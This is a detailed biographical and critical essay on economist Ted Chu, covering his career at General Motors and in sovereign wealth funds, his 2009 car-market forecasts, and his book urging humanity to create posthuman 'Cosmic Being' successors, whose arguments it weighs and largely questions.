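# Ted Chu: from corporate chief economist to advocate of posthuman successors

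## Who Ted Chu is and how he trained as an economist

Ted Chu is an economist who grew up in China, earned his doctorate in the United States and spent most of his career studying economies and markets for large institutions, including General Motors, the sovereign wealth funds of Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, and the World Bank Group. In 2014 he published *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential*, in which he argued that humanity should create beings far more intelligent than itself and let them carry evolution into the cosmos. He called such a being a CoBe, short for Cosmic Being. This book is the reason he comes up in debates about artificial intelligence.

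A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned fund that invests a country's surplus, often from oil. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the human body and mind. The wish to exceed those limits is much older than the technology. According to *A Brief History of Transhumanism and its Critics*, people in many cultures questioned whether death was inevitable and dreamed of powers they lacked.

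A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, or that humans make, and that far exceeds human abilities. *Against the Empire* (2008), a paper on advanced civilisations, requires the gap to be so wide that the being no longer clearly counts as human by present standards. A posthuman may start out as a person or as a machine. Chu seems to have allowed for both, since he embraces the possibility of "becoming or creating entirely new life-forms", according to Civilization Emerging's *Human Purpose And Transhuman Potential*, a short description of his book.

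*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a philosophical commentary, notes that before Chu proposed artificial heirs, the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994 had suggested that it could be desirable for artificial successors to replace human beings. Moravec and Minsky built machines for a living, whereas Chu advised executives and investors. Michael Zimmerman (2014), in his *Book review* for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, thought this background might help Chu reach industrialists and financiers much as the inventor Ray Kurzweil had reached Silicon Valley. He also thought that a Chinese upbringing and an American graduate education would help Chu get a hearing in the two countries most likely to decide the matter. These were guesses, and they appeared in a journal with ties to a supporter of the book. The journal's publisher was the Institute for Ethics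 and Emerging Technologies, whose executive director, James Hughes, had already endorsed the book in the book publisher's blurb, *About the Book* (2014).

According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), proposals to let AIs succeed humanity have gradually gained momentum in recent years. Journalists and critics now call this view AI successionism. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) quotes Sigal Samuel's definition from the news site Vox, which says that successionists see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if people went extinct as a result. Torres argues that the label is too narrow because many transhumanists reject AI heirs but still want a posthuman species to displace the present one, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

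### Childhood and degrees

Chu's full name is Ted Haoquan Chu. It appears in Cai's China Daily article *It's Not a Deadend for the American Automobile Market* (2009) and in the speaker note for *China in the Global Economy*, a talk Chu gave on May 12, 2010.

Sources disagree about where Chu came from. When the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, hired him in 2010, aiCIO, a trade publication for investment officers, called him "Singapore-born" in *ADIA Hires Former GM Economist to Improve Investment Decisions* (2010). His own author biography, on the bookseller AbeBooks' page *Ted Chu*, describes him as "born and raised in China". The podcast host Nikola Danaylov reprinted that biography in *Ted Chu on Transhumanism* (2014), so the reprint is not separate evidence. But Danaylov had also talked with Chu for 70 minutes, and his summary describes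 a personal story that starts in a poor family in China.

China is much better supported than Singapore as Chu's birthplace. aiCIO quoted the fund's announcement to describe Chu's new job, but the fuller report of that announcement, Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi Investment Authority appoints Ted Chu as chief economist*, doesn't mention a birthplace. The source of aiCIO's claim about Singapore is unknown. aiCIO was also careless about the fund itself, writing that it "produces more than 95% of the oil" of the United Arab Emirates. The oil belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, and the fund invests the proceeds.

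The sources agree on Chu's degrees. He took a BA in economic management at Fudan University in Shanghai, in 1986 according to the speaker note for his 2010 talk, and in the School of Management according to Gulf News. He then earned a master's degree and a PhD in economics at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. The speaker note gives 1991 for both degrees. *Professor Ted Chu*, a biography on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with technological risk, gives the same year for the PhD. He may well have received the master's earlier, since American departments often award one on the way to the doctorate.

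### The thesis and the production frontier

According to the author biography on AbeBooks, Chu wrote his thesis on the "production efficiency frontier". This is a standard subject in economics, but his published biographies don't give the thesis's title, data or findings.

A production frontier is the most output that anyone can get from given inputs with the best known methods. If the best car plant makes 100 cars a day and another makes 80 with the same number of workers, the same machines and the same supply of steel, the second plant is 80% efficient. This measure covers only physical output, so a plant can be 100% efficient even if nobody wants to buy its cars.

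The weaker plant can catch up with the frontier by copying what the best plant does, going from 80 cars to 100 without inventing anything. To move the frontier, somebody has to find a way to get 120 cars from inputs that never yielded more than 100 before. A country that imports foreign machinery and management is mostly catching up, while the firm that designed the machinery moved the frontier.

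Catching up and moving the frontier can pull in opposite directions, which is why economists measure them separately. Say that the best plant goes from 100 cars to 120 while the weaker plant goes from 80 to 90. The weaker plant now makes 12.5% more cars than it did, and yet its efficiency has dropped from 80% to 75%, since 90 is only three quarters of 120. The growth in its output splits into two factors:

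90/80 = (0.75/0.80) × (120/100) = 0.9375 × 1.2 = 1.125

The 1.2 measures how far the frontier moved. The 0.9375 measures how the plant's efficiency changed, and because it is below 1, the plant has fallen further behind the frontier. A manager who looked only at the output figures would report a good year.

All of this requires knowing where the frontier is, which economists have to estimate from data on real plants, farms or banks. Much of the research is about how to do that. For example, *Alternative Approaches to Technical Efficiency Estimation* (Li, 1991) compared data envelopment analysis with the stochastic frontier approach, both then fairly new. It was a doctoral thesis at McMaster University in Canada, written when Chu was finishing his own.

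Data envelopment analysis builds the frontier from the best performers in the sample. If one plant makes 100 cars with 1,000 workers and another makes 60 cars with 500, a half-and-half mixture would make 80 cars with 750 workers. A real plant that makes 60 cars with 750 workers therefore scores 60/80, or 75%. The method needs no formula for how cars are made. Its weakness is that it treats the whole shortfall as inefficiency, even if a flood closed the plant for a week.

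The stochastic frontier approach makes room for luck. The economist writes output as

y = f(x) · exp(v − u)

where f(x) is the frontier output for the inputs x, v is random noise that can help or hurt, and u is inefficiency, which can never be less than zero. A plant's efficiency is exp(−u), so an 80% efficient plant has a u of about 0.22. The flood now goes into v, where it belongs. In exchange the economist has to assume a shape for f and a statistical distribution for u, and a wrong assumption will distort the scores. Whether Chu used one of these methods, and on what industry, does not appear in any of his biographies.

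The same author biography links the thesis to Chu's later work. It says the thesis "foreshadowed" the focus of his "second career", independent research on humanity's place in the universe with special reference to robotics, artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nanotechnology. This is best read as a connection that Chu, or someone writing on his behalf, made afterwards. The biography dates from around the book's publication and says the second career began fifteen years earlier, which would be about 1999, eight years after his doctorate. The Lifeboat Foundation's version is otherwise similar, but at this point it leaves out the thesis and says the research builds on a "lifelong interest in the frontiers of evolutionary progress".

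The main link between Chu's thesis and his 2014 book is the word "frontier". Chu was fond of it, and a passage from the book quoted in the blurb begins "Today we stand at a new frontier." In efficiency research, however, a frontier is a curve that economists estimate from existing producers. The best of them scores 100% even if all of them are bad. Economists can see in the data that the frontier has moved only after someone has moved it, and they can't learn from the data what lies beyond it or whether anyone ought to go there. A thesis on production efficiency therefore could not have answered those two questions, which are the subject of the book.

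The link may still be real. A student who spends years on the difference between catching up and moving the frontier could easily come to care more about moving it, and Chu's argument for posthuman successors is also about moving a frontier. But this is a guess about temperament, and supporting it would require evidence from the thesis itself or from something Chu wrote in the early 1990s.

### Consulting and the World Bank before 1996

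The speaker note for Chu's 2010 talk has the fullest dates for his early jobs:

| Years | Employer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1992 | Arthur D. Little | Staff consultant |
| 1992–1994 | Decision Focus | Associate |
| 1995–1996 | World Bank | Macroeconomist |

Chu's four years at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little overlap with his doctorate by about three, so if the dates are right, he was already working as a consultant while he wrote his thesis. This fits his author biography from around 2014, which lists twenty-five years as a business economist. That would mean he started in about 1989, two years before his PhD.

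Some later biographies blur what he did at Arthur D. Little. AbeBooks and the Lifeboat Foundation both say he held positions "as macroeconomist for the World Bank and Arthur D. Little". A macroeconomist studies whole economies, including their growth, inflation, interest rates and trade. But the speaker note lists him as a staff consultant at Arthur D. Little, and Millennium Institute's *Ted Chu*, a profile on the site of an organisation he later advised, gives "management consultant". Those titles are more specific, and the shared phrase seems to combine two different jobs.

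Decision Focus, a management science firm in Silicon Valley, used mathematical models to help clients make decisions. Chu specialised there in energy and environmental economics, according to Gulf News. This was his first job after his doctorate that did not overlap with it, and it focused more on particular industries than on national economies.

He turned to national economies at the World Bank, but sources disagree about where he worked. According to the Millennium Institute profile, Chu worked at the World Bank twice, "first as macroeconomist in EBRD". That cannot be right as it stands, because the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) is a separate institution based in London. Gulf News placed him in the World Bank's Central and Eastern European division in Washington. The World Bank's own biography, *Ted Chu*, lists an earlier period of work for the Bank but does not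 name a division or mention the EBRD.

The Washington version is more credible. It comes from the announcement of Chu's appointment in Abu Dhabi, fourteen years after the job ended, and it agrees with the Bank's own biography and with the speaker note from the same year. The World Bank's main lending arm is the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), whose initials differ from EBRD by one letter, and the EBRD lends in the same part of Europe that Chu's division covered. Either similarity could have led a writer to use the wrong initials, though nobody has explained the error.

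Chu stayed at the Bank for about a year. In 1996 he left Washington's public institutions for a car company, General Motors.

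## His posts at General Motors, in Abu Dhabi and after

Chu worked for General Motors (GM) from 1996 to 2010. GM's economists mainly forecast economic growth and vehicle sales in countries around the world, according to NetEase's speaker profile *G. Mustafa Mohatarem*, from a 2013 car industry forum. A carmaker needs these forecasts because a new plant or model takes years to prepare, and demand may fall in that time.

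The fullest account of his GM jobs is the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) press release announcing his hiring. ADIA listed him as GM's senior economist for Asia and the Pacific, and as its manager of economic and industry analysis for the Americas, Asia Pacific, and the Middle East and Africa, but gave no dates for those jobs. From 2006, according to ADIA, he was GM's chief economist and director of global economic and industry analysis, and supported the executive committee on investment decisions, business planning and strategic research. The EconBiz catalogue also lists a 2005 paper of his on the value and future of the Chinese currency.

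### The title of chief economist

Later biographies of Chu regularly say that he was GM's chief economist, the senior economist who forecasts markets and advises the company's leaders, but G. Mustafa Mohatarem held that title throughout Chu's time there. GM appointed Mohatarem on March 1, 1995, according to NetEase, and he held the post until 2018, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *G. Mustafa Mohatarem*. Elaine Buckberg took over that year, according to the Kenan Institute's *Elaine Buckberg*.

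WardsAuto (2007) named Mohatarem as GM's chief economist in a report on that year's sales forecasts, within the period that ADIA gave to Chu. A biography written years later might omit an interruption. Documents from Chu's last two years at GM also give him other titles. The most direct evidence is the title slide of his talk, *Economic and Auto Industry Outlook* (2009), at a symposium of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The bank's programme, *Sixteenth Annual Automotive Outlook Symposium* (2009), is nearly as direct.

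| Date | Source | Chu's title at GM |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | Cai, English translation | Director of global economic and industry analysis, and lead economist |
| June 2009 | Chu's slides | Lead Economist and Director of Global Industry Analysis |
| June 2009 | Chicago Fed programme | Lead Economist |
| May 2010 | Speaker note | Senior manager of economic and industry analysis, and professional fellow |
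| September 2010 | ADIA's press release | Chief Economist and Director of Global Economic & Industry Analysis, since 2006 |

The Chinese text of Cai's interview has only the director's title.

Titles may have differed by unit. Mohatarem's slides for a 2016 talk, *Peak or Plateau*, carry the unit name "Global Economics and Trade", whereas Chu ran industry analysis, so each man could have been the senior economist in his own unit. Someone may also have treated "lead economist" and "chief economist" as the same title. The World Bank's biography lists Chu as "chief economist and director of global industry analysis", which differs from his own 2009 slide by one word. The May 2010 description "senior manager" fits either explanation, since he could have held a manager's grade and a separate working title at the same time.

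The evidence best supports describing Chu as GM's lead economist and director of global industry analysis. The record doesn't show who first called him "chief" economist, or why.

### The forecast of June 2009

Chu was forecasting demand for cars at GM when he spoke in Detroit on June 5, 2009. GM had filed for bankruptcy days earlier, having run out of money because car sales had fallen. The next month a new company bought most of GM's assets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (TARP was the US government's financial rescue programme).

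His slides show that American spending on new vehicles fell 24% between December 2007 and March 2009, while spending on all durable goods fell 9% and spending on used cars fell only 6.6%. One slide gives the fall in total consumer spending as 3%, but another gives it as 0.8%. The 3% is probably a slip, because it matches the line for non-durable goods.

Another slide counted vehicle sales per 1,000 people:

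| Slump | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 to 1932 | 43.8 | 10.7 | 76% |
| 1978 to 1982 | 69.4 | 45.5 | 34% |
| 2000 to 2009 | 63.1 | 34.2 | 46% |

The last row covers a longer period than the others, and 2009 was not yet half over. Still, the fall lies between the Depression and the slump of the early 1980s, which matches Chu's description of the economy. He noted that some people thought nothing was fundamentally wrong and the country was going through two recessions at once. Others thought consumers had taken on too much debt and were now facing the consequences. Chu himself thought this was "perhaps a Great Recession", something between the Great Depression and a normal recession. If so, he expected a gradual recovery and no sharp rebound.

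He also expected demand for cars to bounce back more strongly than the economy. He had explained part of his reasoning to Cai a week earlier. Americans scrapped about 12.5 million vehicles a year, and the driving-age population grew by about 2 million. If each new driver bought a car, the country would need about 14.5 million new vehicles a year to keep up. The Chicago Fed (2010) later reported that 10.4 million cars and light trucks were sold in 2009. At that rate the number of cars on the road would shrink while the number of drivers grew, which could not go on for long unless Americans gave up driving. Chu thought they wouldn't, because most lived in suburbs with no other way to get around.

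This is a good argument that sales will recover, but it doesn't establish when. People can keep their old cars for longer, which lowers scrappage. Chu knew this, and told Cai that Americans were already waiting longer to replace their cars.

His dated forecasts were less accurate than his general argument. The Chicago Fed's summary of the symposium, *Economy to Turn the Corner in 2010* (2009), reported his prediction that total US vehicle sales would rise above 16 million by the end of 2012. His slides also had a table of expected growth in gross domestic product (GDP). The outcomes below are rounded from later US government figures.

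| | Chu, June 2009 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2010 | 2.5% | about 2.7% |
| GDP growth, 2011 | 4.6% | about 1.6% |
| GDP growth, 2012 | 4.6% | about 2.3% |
| Annual vehicle sales above 16 million | by the end of 2012 | 2014 |

The figure for 2010 was almost exactly right, but the next two were far too high. The table implies growth of about 12% over the three years, while the economy grew by less than 7%. Growth of 4.6% two years in a row is also hard to reconcile with the gradual recovery Chu described in the same talk. The numbers may not have been entirely his own, since the slide lists outside forecasters and the US Treasury as sources, as well as GM.

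Other forecasters were too hopeful as well. In December 2010 the median forecast at another Chicago Fed symposium, which ForexLive reprinted, was still for 3.0% growth in 2011. The Fed's median forecast in 2009 had been for 3.2% growth in 2010, compared with Chu's 2.5%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Fed measured growth from one fourth quarter to the next, while Chu's figures appear to compare whole years. Even for 2008, which was already over, the Fed's figure was a fall of 0.8% and Chu's was a rise of 1.1%.

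Chu was right that car sales would grow faster than the economy. Sales of cars and light trucks rose by well over a third between 2009 and 2012, several times as fast as GDP. The slower timetable in Cai's interview also proved accurate. GM had predicted a market of about 16 million vehicles in roughly five years, and Chu added that the old level of more than 17 million would be hard to reach in that time. By January 2016 Mohatarem was reporting record sales, in a recovery he called one of the slowest since the Second World War.

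Chu was too cautious about China's car market. He told the symposium that it had overtaken America's sooner than he expected. He also predicted that America would briefly retake the lead once its sales picked up, but America never retook it.

In *Will the U.S. Auto Market Come Back?*, Chu and Su (2010) called the industry's recovery "inevitable" but thought a quick return to the old peak unlikely, because jobs and housing were recovering slowly and energy prices were higher. This forecast was more accurate than the 2009 growth table.

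In the Chinese text of Cai's interview, Chu calls manufacturing a sunset industry in the United States, but his slides from a week later read "no sunset for the economy and auto industry". The statements are compatible if the first is about where people make cars and the second is about how many Americans buy. Chu told Cai that America's next leap would come from biology and artificial intelligence, and that the country shouldn't try to win back factory jobs. He ended his last slide by asking whether America would "stand on the next frontier".

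### The M3 model

At GM, Chu also led the development of the M3 model with the Millennium Institute, according to the institute's profile of him. The profile doesn't explain what M3 stands for, what the model calculated or whether GM used it.

Judging by the institute's other work, M3 may have been a system dynamics model. Shilling (2013), in *Eco-Eco-System Dynamics*, describes the institute's Threshold21 model, which analyses strategies for sustainable development, as an example of system dynamics. Such models follow stocks, such as the number of cars on the road, and the flows that raise or lower them, such as sales and scrappage. They also include feedback. If sales fall, the average car gets older and repairs cost more, so eventually more owners replace their cars and sales rise again. An economist could have used such a model to estimate when postponed car purchases would return, but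 whether M3 did anything like this is a guess.

### Abu Dhabi, 2010

ADIA announced Chu's appointment in early September 2010. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi appoints new wealth fund chief economist* reported that the post was new, and The National's *Fund invests again in new talent* called him the fund's first chief economist. The National linked the appointment to an effort to make the fund more professional and more open. ADIA had published its first annual review only that March.

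His job was to analyse the world economy and particular regions, and to make recommendations based on the results. He worked in the fund's Strategy Unit, run by Jean-Paul Villain, where he also helped develop and assess investment strategies across different kinds of assets.

ADIA's *2010 Review* describes how the unit's advice turned into investments. Its staff looked for new trends in the world economy and compared how different assets might do under each. They then recommended a long-term mix of more than two dozen kinds of assets, which the fund called its "neutral benchmark". That year, for example, the mix allowed 35% to 45% for shares in developed countries and 10% to 20% for government bonds. A change to the benchmark went to the Strategy Committee, then to the Investment Committee and finally to the Managing Director, who had to approve it. The investment departments received instructions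 only after that approval. Outside firms managed about 80% of the money.

Zimmerman was wrong to call Chu the "former head of investments for Abu Dhabi" in his review of the book. Chu advised on investments in a unit that someone else ran, and Abu Dhabi law left the decisions to the Managing Director. ADIA was also only one of the bodies that invested for the emirate's government. The mistake matters a little because Zimmerman used Chu's background in finance to argue that powerful people might listen to him, though an adviser at one of the world's largest funds may well have had their attention.

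None of Chu's biographies gives the date he left ADIA. He had left by the time Danaylov's interview page described him, in 2014, as a professor at New York University Abu Dhabi.

### Washington, Riyadh and later posts

In September 2014, Chu became chief economist of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to and invests in private companies in developing countries. The World Bank's biography and the World Economic Forum's profile both give this date. The Forum also lists an article by Chu on human development and global growth, in which he argued that the slowdown since the financial crisis had both cyclical and structural causes. Cyclical causes, such as weak spending after a crash, pass in time, while structural causes, such as an ageing workforce, remain after spending recovers.

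His next known employer was Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Saudi PIF Hires Ted Chu* (2019) reported on March 17 that the fund had hired him as chief economist. According to Funds Global MENA (2019), the fund managed around $250 billion at the time and wanted to pass $600 billion by 2020. It also planned to hire 250 more employees and open offices in London and the United States. Neither report described his duties.

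It is unclear whether he went straight from the IFC to Riyadh. Funds Global MENA wrote that he had been the IFC's chief economist "since September 2014", which could mean that he stayed until 2019, but the article is unreliable about his career. It calls Decision Focus, the management science firm where he worked in the early 1990s, a medical startup.

The Millennium Institute's profile also lists a period as a research scholar at Luohan Academy in China, but gives no dates. The academy's *Resident Scholars* page lists an address in a Hangzhou business park named after the technology company Alibaba. Its page for the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh describes its mission as helping societies deal with the challenges of the digital era.

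The same profile lists Chu as the institute's Chief Economic Advisor. This is probably his most recent post, because the profile lists the Saudi fund and Luohan Academy as past posts. But the profile is undated, so he may no longer hold the role, and it doesn't give the year he started. The dates he left the IFC, the Saudi fund and the academy are also unknown.

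## Teaching, private research and the making of the book

Chu said in the March 2014 podcast interview that a personal crisis led him to philosophy. According to Danaylov's summary of the interview, Chu grew up poor in China, had an "existential midlife crisis" at 29 and began to search for the meaning of life. He later survived the attacks of September 11, 2001, but lost the manuscript of his book in them.

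Chu is the only source for all of this. Danaylov doesn't say in his summary where Chu was that day, what the manuscript contained or whether he had a copy. The story is plausible because the National Association for Business Economics, the American professional body for economists in Chu's line of work, was holding its annual meeting that week at the Marriott hotel in the World Trade Center, but nothing in his biographies shows that he attended.

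The crisis seems to have come several years before the research. If Chu was about 22 when he finished his bachelor's degree in 1986, he turned 29 in about 1993, when he worked at Decision Focus. The research that his AbeBooks biography calls his "second career" began in about 1999, and he had a full-time job for nearly all of it.

| Date | Private research | Paid work at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 1993 (estimate) | Crisis at 29 | Decision Focus |
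| About 1999 | "Second career" begins | General Motors |
| September 2001 | Loses the manuscript | General Motors |
| 2007 | Founds the CoBe Institute | General Motors |
| Early 2014 | Publishes the book | New York University Abu Dhabi |

If these dates are right, Chu had been working for about two years when he lost the manuscript, which was most likely an early version of the book he published in 2014. In that case, he had to write at least part of it again, and the second attempt took another twelve years.

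A crisis of meaning might lead an economist out of economics because economists mostly take people's goals as given and ask how to reach them at the least cost. That is little help to someone who doubts whether the goals are worth reaching. Zimmerman found it striking that an author with Chu's training treated prosperity mainly as a means, and he took the book's central question to be why we are here. Chu had no degree in philosophy, but according to his AbeBooks biography, he read widely in evolutionary theory, history, politics, philosophy and the religions of East and West.

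### The CoBe Institute and ChangCe

Chu founded the CoBe Institute in Michigan in 2007, according to the Millennium Institute's profile. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography describes it as a nonprofit that he set up as part of his research. His biographies mention no staff, publications, events or donors, so it may have been little more than a legal entity for his own project.

If the institute had its name from the start, the name is evidence that Chu had settled on the idea of the Cosmic Being by 2007, while he was still at GM and seven years before he published it.

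His biographies from 2014 also list him as a senior scholar at ChangCe, an independent think tank in Beijing, but don't say what he studied there or when he joined. The AbeBooks biography adds that Chu had been president of the Greater Washington Professional Forum, probably before he left Washington in 1996. It also mentions "a national award for dedicated community service", while the Millennium Institute's later profile mentions "many awards". He may have won more in between, but neither page names any of them.

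### Teaching

Chu taught at four universities. The Millennium Institute's profile lists adjunct (part-time) professorships at three of them: the University of Michigan, Lawrence Technological University and Northwood University. All three are in Michigan, so Chu probably taught there during his years at GM, though the profile gives no dates or subjects.

His post at New York University Abu Dhabi was more substantial. Biographies written while he held it, around the time of the book, call him a "clinical professor" of economics. One of these is on his guest page for Coast to Coast AM, an American late-night radio show. The World Bank's biography and the Millennium Institute's profile, both written after he left the post, call him a "professor of practice". Either could be the official title, but the difference matters little because American universities use both for people they hire for their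 professional experience, usually without tenure.

He was at the university by March 19, 2014, when Danaylov published the interview. A Brazilian magazine still described him as a professor there on July 28, though its biography closely follows the older ones and may have been out of date. He joined the IFC in September. The Millennium Institute's profile dates the professorship only to 2014, which suggests a short stay. None of these biographies names a course he taught, but they list his research subjects at the time as globalisation, the frontiers of technology and institutions, and what he called "posthuman economics".

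### Posthuman economics

Chu explained what he meant by a posthuman economy in an email interview with a Brazilian magazine that belongs to an institute at the Jesuit university Unisinos. Junges and Gallas (2014) published his answers in Portuguese translation as *A fabricação de uma nova humanidade* ("The manufacture of a new humanity").

He started from the premise that today's economy consists of one kind of agent, the human being. People differ, but he thought they mostly want the same things. Nearly everyone likes meat and would enjoy a house by the sea in a warm climate. So people eat more meat as they get richer, and houses with a sea view cost far more than those without one. A posthuman society would also contain enhanced humans, robots and cyborgs, and their wants would vary far more than ours.

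Economists usually hold tastes fixed and study the effects of changes in incomes, prices or technology, but Chu let tastes change as well. He expected that most of the new beings would have no wish or need to eat meat. Demand for farmland would then fall, and people could give much of it back to nature. He thought the inhabitants of this world would produce far more than we do and enjoy things we can't imagine, so they wouldn't be poor.

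Chu's basic reasoning is sound. Scarcity stops mattering if nobody wants the scarce thing, whereas extra production can't end the scarcity of sea views, because the coast is only so long. But Chu overstated how alike people are when he said that meat consumption rises with wealth without exception. Rich Jains and many rich Hindus stay vegetarian. Their example helps his argument a little, because it shows that a change in tastes can hold demand down even when incomes rise.

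The larger difficulty is that meat is only one use of the Earth. Earlier in the same interview, Chu said that superintelligent beings would need an incredible amount of energy and would find ways to use most, if not all, of the sun's output. If they took all of it, none would reach the fields they had given back to nature. They could take nearly all of it and still spare the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. But then the Earth's condition would depend on whether they chose to spare it, and we can't infer that choice from their lack of interest in meat.

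Chu also expected posthumans to change how much regulation an economy needs. He told Junges and Gallas that Adam Smith's "invisible hand", by which people who pursue their own profit also benefit others, works only under suitable rules and institutions. Too many rules discourage creative work, and too few let some capitalists gain unfairly at other people's expense. The problem is worst for public goods such as clean air, which people can enjoy without paying. He thought regulated capitalism had done better than any other system tried, and that its defects would last as long as people remained human, because humans are born with both selfish motives and moral feelings.

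His solution was to change the agent. Enhanced humans or self-aware robots might have stronger altruistic motives, and a society of such agents might not need such strict rules. Suppose a filter costs a factory owner $1,000 and saves 100 neighbours $50 each in medical bills, or $5,000 in total. A purely selfish owner won't install it, so the state needs a law and an inspector. But an owner who values a dollar saved by her neighbours at more than 20 cents of her own will install it voluntarily, because their $5,000 saving is then worth more to her than the $1,000 cost.

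A moderate amount of altruism could replace a good deal of regulation. But Chu didn't explain why the new agents would be altruistic, only that such agents might become possible. The same profit-seeking firms that he thought needed strict rules would build the agents, and they would have reasons to build ones that served the firm. If governments loosened the rules before anyone could check the agents' motives, the result could be worse than what we have now. Chu did accept that the risks would grow with the pace of development.

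The same issue of the magazine, IHU On-Line (2014), has an interview with Hazel Henderson, a writer on sustainable development, about economics and "conscious evolution". Chu used that phrase for evolution that intelligent beings deliberately pursue, while Henderson used it for people's growing awareness of their situation, which she saw in renewable energy, local currencies and the Occupy Wall Street protests. She complained that economists assume a fixed human nature and ignore people's capacity to share and cooperate. Chu also assumed that human nature was fixed and thought it limited what culture could achieve, so he looked to new kinds of beings for the improvement that Henderson expected from existing humans.

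Chu's third claim, which he made to Junges and Gallas, was that human beings had largely used up their potential for growth and had become a bottleneck, which made it harder to deal with problems such as ageing populations and environmental damage. He knew that many people thought human creativity had no limit, but he replied that people see the limits of an old solution only after a radically new one appears. Before the Industrial Revolution, population tended to outgrow the food supply until war, famine or disease cut it back, and in his view people understood the limits of farming only after industry had gone beyond them.

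This reply is weak. If the limits of an old solution are visible only afterwards, Chu couldn't have seen in 2014 that humanity had reached its own. The history is also doubtful. The economist Thomas Malthus, after whom this trap is named, described it in 1798, when industry had hardly begun to raise ordinary people's living standards. He saw the limit while living under it, though he didn't foresee the way out. Chu's claim about the human bottleneck therefore needs ordinary evidence, such as a slowdown in invention that better machines or schools couldn't reverse, and he offered none in the interview.

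### The book and the return to economics

Origin Press, a small publisher in San Rafael, California, published *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential: A Cosmic Vision of Our Future Evolution* in 2014. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies first posted a review of the book on February 12. The review was the 24th most viewed of more than 1,000 articles on the institute's blog that year, according to IEET (2014). The ebook has 486 pages in the catalogue of Hoopla, a digital lending service for libraries. The Brazilian magazine gave "our future evolution" in the subtitle as "our future revolution".

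The publisher used Chu's business career to promote the book. Its blurb, *About the Book*, introduces him as "formerly the chief economist of General Motors", though the documents from his last years there don't support that title. It also calls him a polymath and presents the book as an alternative to the "scientific reductionism" of other writing on transhumanism.

The book won the gold award for philosophy and an honourable mention in science in the 2014 INDIES, the annual prizes of Foreword Reviews, a magazine that covers independent publishers. Librarians and booksellers judge these trade awards, so the gold award is better evidence that the book impressed general readers than that philosophers accepted its argument.

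By September 2014, about seven months after that first review, Chu was chief economist of the IFC. The World Bank's biography of him from this period covers corporate strategy, public policy, multinational operations and financial assets. It leaves out the book and the CoBe Institute, probably because his views about the cosmos had no bearing on his appointment at a development bank.

He seems to have kept his interest in the subject. The Millennium Institute's profile, written after he moved to the Saudi fund in 2019, mentions the book and credits him with a "deep philosophical passion" for how human development can serve cosmic evolution. His known writing after the book is mostly economics, such as the article on global growth that the World Economic Forum lists. Organism Earth, an online library, has one document under his name and introduces him as "Economist and Philosopher", above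 a copy of the World Bank biography, which describes him only as an economist.

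## What he argued about artificial intelligence and human successors

Chu argued in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* that humanity exists to create its own successors. He got there in five steps:

1. Evolution has no final species. It has gone on across the universe for about 14 billion years, and nothing suggests that it stopped with us.
2. Humanity is an end in itself, but it is also a means to something higher.
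3. Happiness and prosperity are worth having, but they are not the highest goal.
4. Until now evolution has been blind. With artificial intelligence, robotics, biotechnology and nanotechnology, people can pursue it on purpose, which Chu called conscious evolution, and so produce a Cosmic Being, or CoBe.
5. Creating that being is therefore humanity's purpose.

In a review for IEET, the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco quotes Chu's definition of a CoBe as an autonomous intelligence that is "spontaneously adaptive and has a will to continuously evolve". Chu wanted new forms of life and intelligence to emerge through variation and selection, as they do in nature but much faster, and did not expect engineers to design a CoBe in detail. He called this attitude "extreme nature-worshipping".

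Chu wrote that "humanity is also a means to a greater end," as quoted in *A Cosmic Vision of Our Future Evolution* (2014), a report on the technology site 33rd Square. In a talk that spring, according to the site's *Ted Chu on the Cosmic Goal of Humanity* (2014), he told his audience to aim less at happiness than at justifying human existence, by working out humanity's place and responsibilities in the universe.

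Chu's argument has trouble getting from facts about evolution to a duty to create successors. Evolution produced Einstein, but it also produced tapeworms, which lost the gut their ancestors had. Any successors we have may be better or worse than we are, and neither possibility obliges us to speed their arrival.

Chu took an answer of sorts from Friedrich Nietzsche, who thought that people need goals to organise their lives and that after the "death of God" they would have to set those goals themselves. Nietzsche proposed the Overman, a higher type of human being, as such a goal, and Chu proposed CoBe. According to Zimmerman, the book's longest chapter is about perspectives, including how people can adopt the one that would justify creating CoBe.

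If people choose their goal, they don't have to derive it from biology, but then someone who chooses human happiness instead has made no mistake. Chu seems to have wanted more than that, since he also wrote that we need to "discover" our higher end. A goal we discover might bind us whether we like it or not, but Chu would have to show that it exists, and he can't do that from the history of evolution.

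His other argument was that a meteor could wipe out humanity and, if self-conscious life is rare, the universe would lose something it might never get back. This is a good reason to protect intelligent life and spread it beyond one planet, but a weaker reason to create CoBe, because people could also deflect the meteor or settle elsewhere themselves. The meteor threat is also not urgent. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, so waiting a century to learn more would add about a one-in-a-million risk of such an impact. War and engineered diseases are more pressing threats, but powerful AI could make them worse.

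### Whether anyone can build a CoBe

Chu considered it settled that CoBe was technically feasible. Prisco quotes his argument that if "mindless natural evolution" could produce conscious minds and geniuses, then people can do at least as much with artificial intelligence. He argued the same for nanotechnology, since the living cell is already a tiny, very complicated machine that somehow came into existence.

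This is a reasonable argument against anyone who thinks that intelligence can't arise from physical processes, since brains are made of ordinary matter and no one designed them. But we can't infer from it how long building an artificial intelligence would take. The sun runs on nuclear fusion, and physicists have understood the basic process since the 1930s, yet no fusion power station was selling electricity when Chu published his book.

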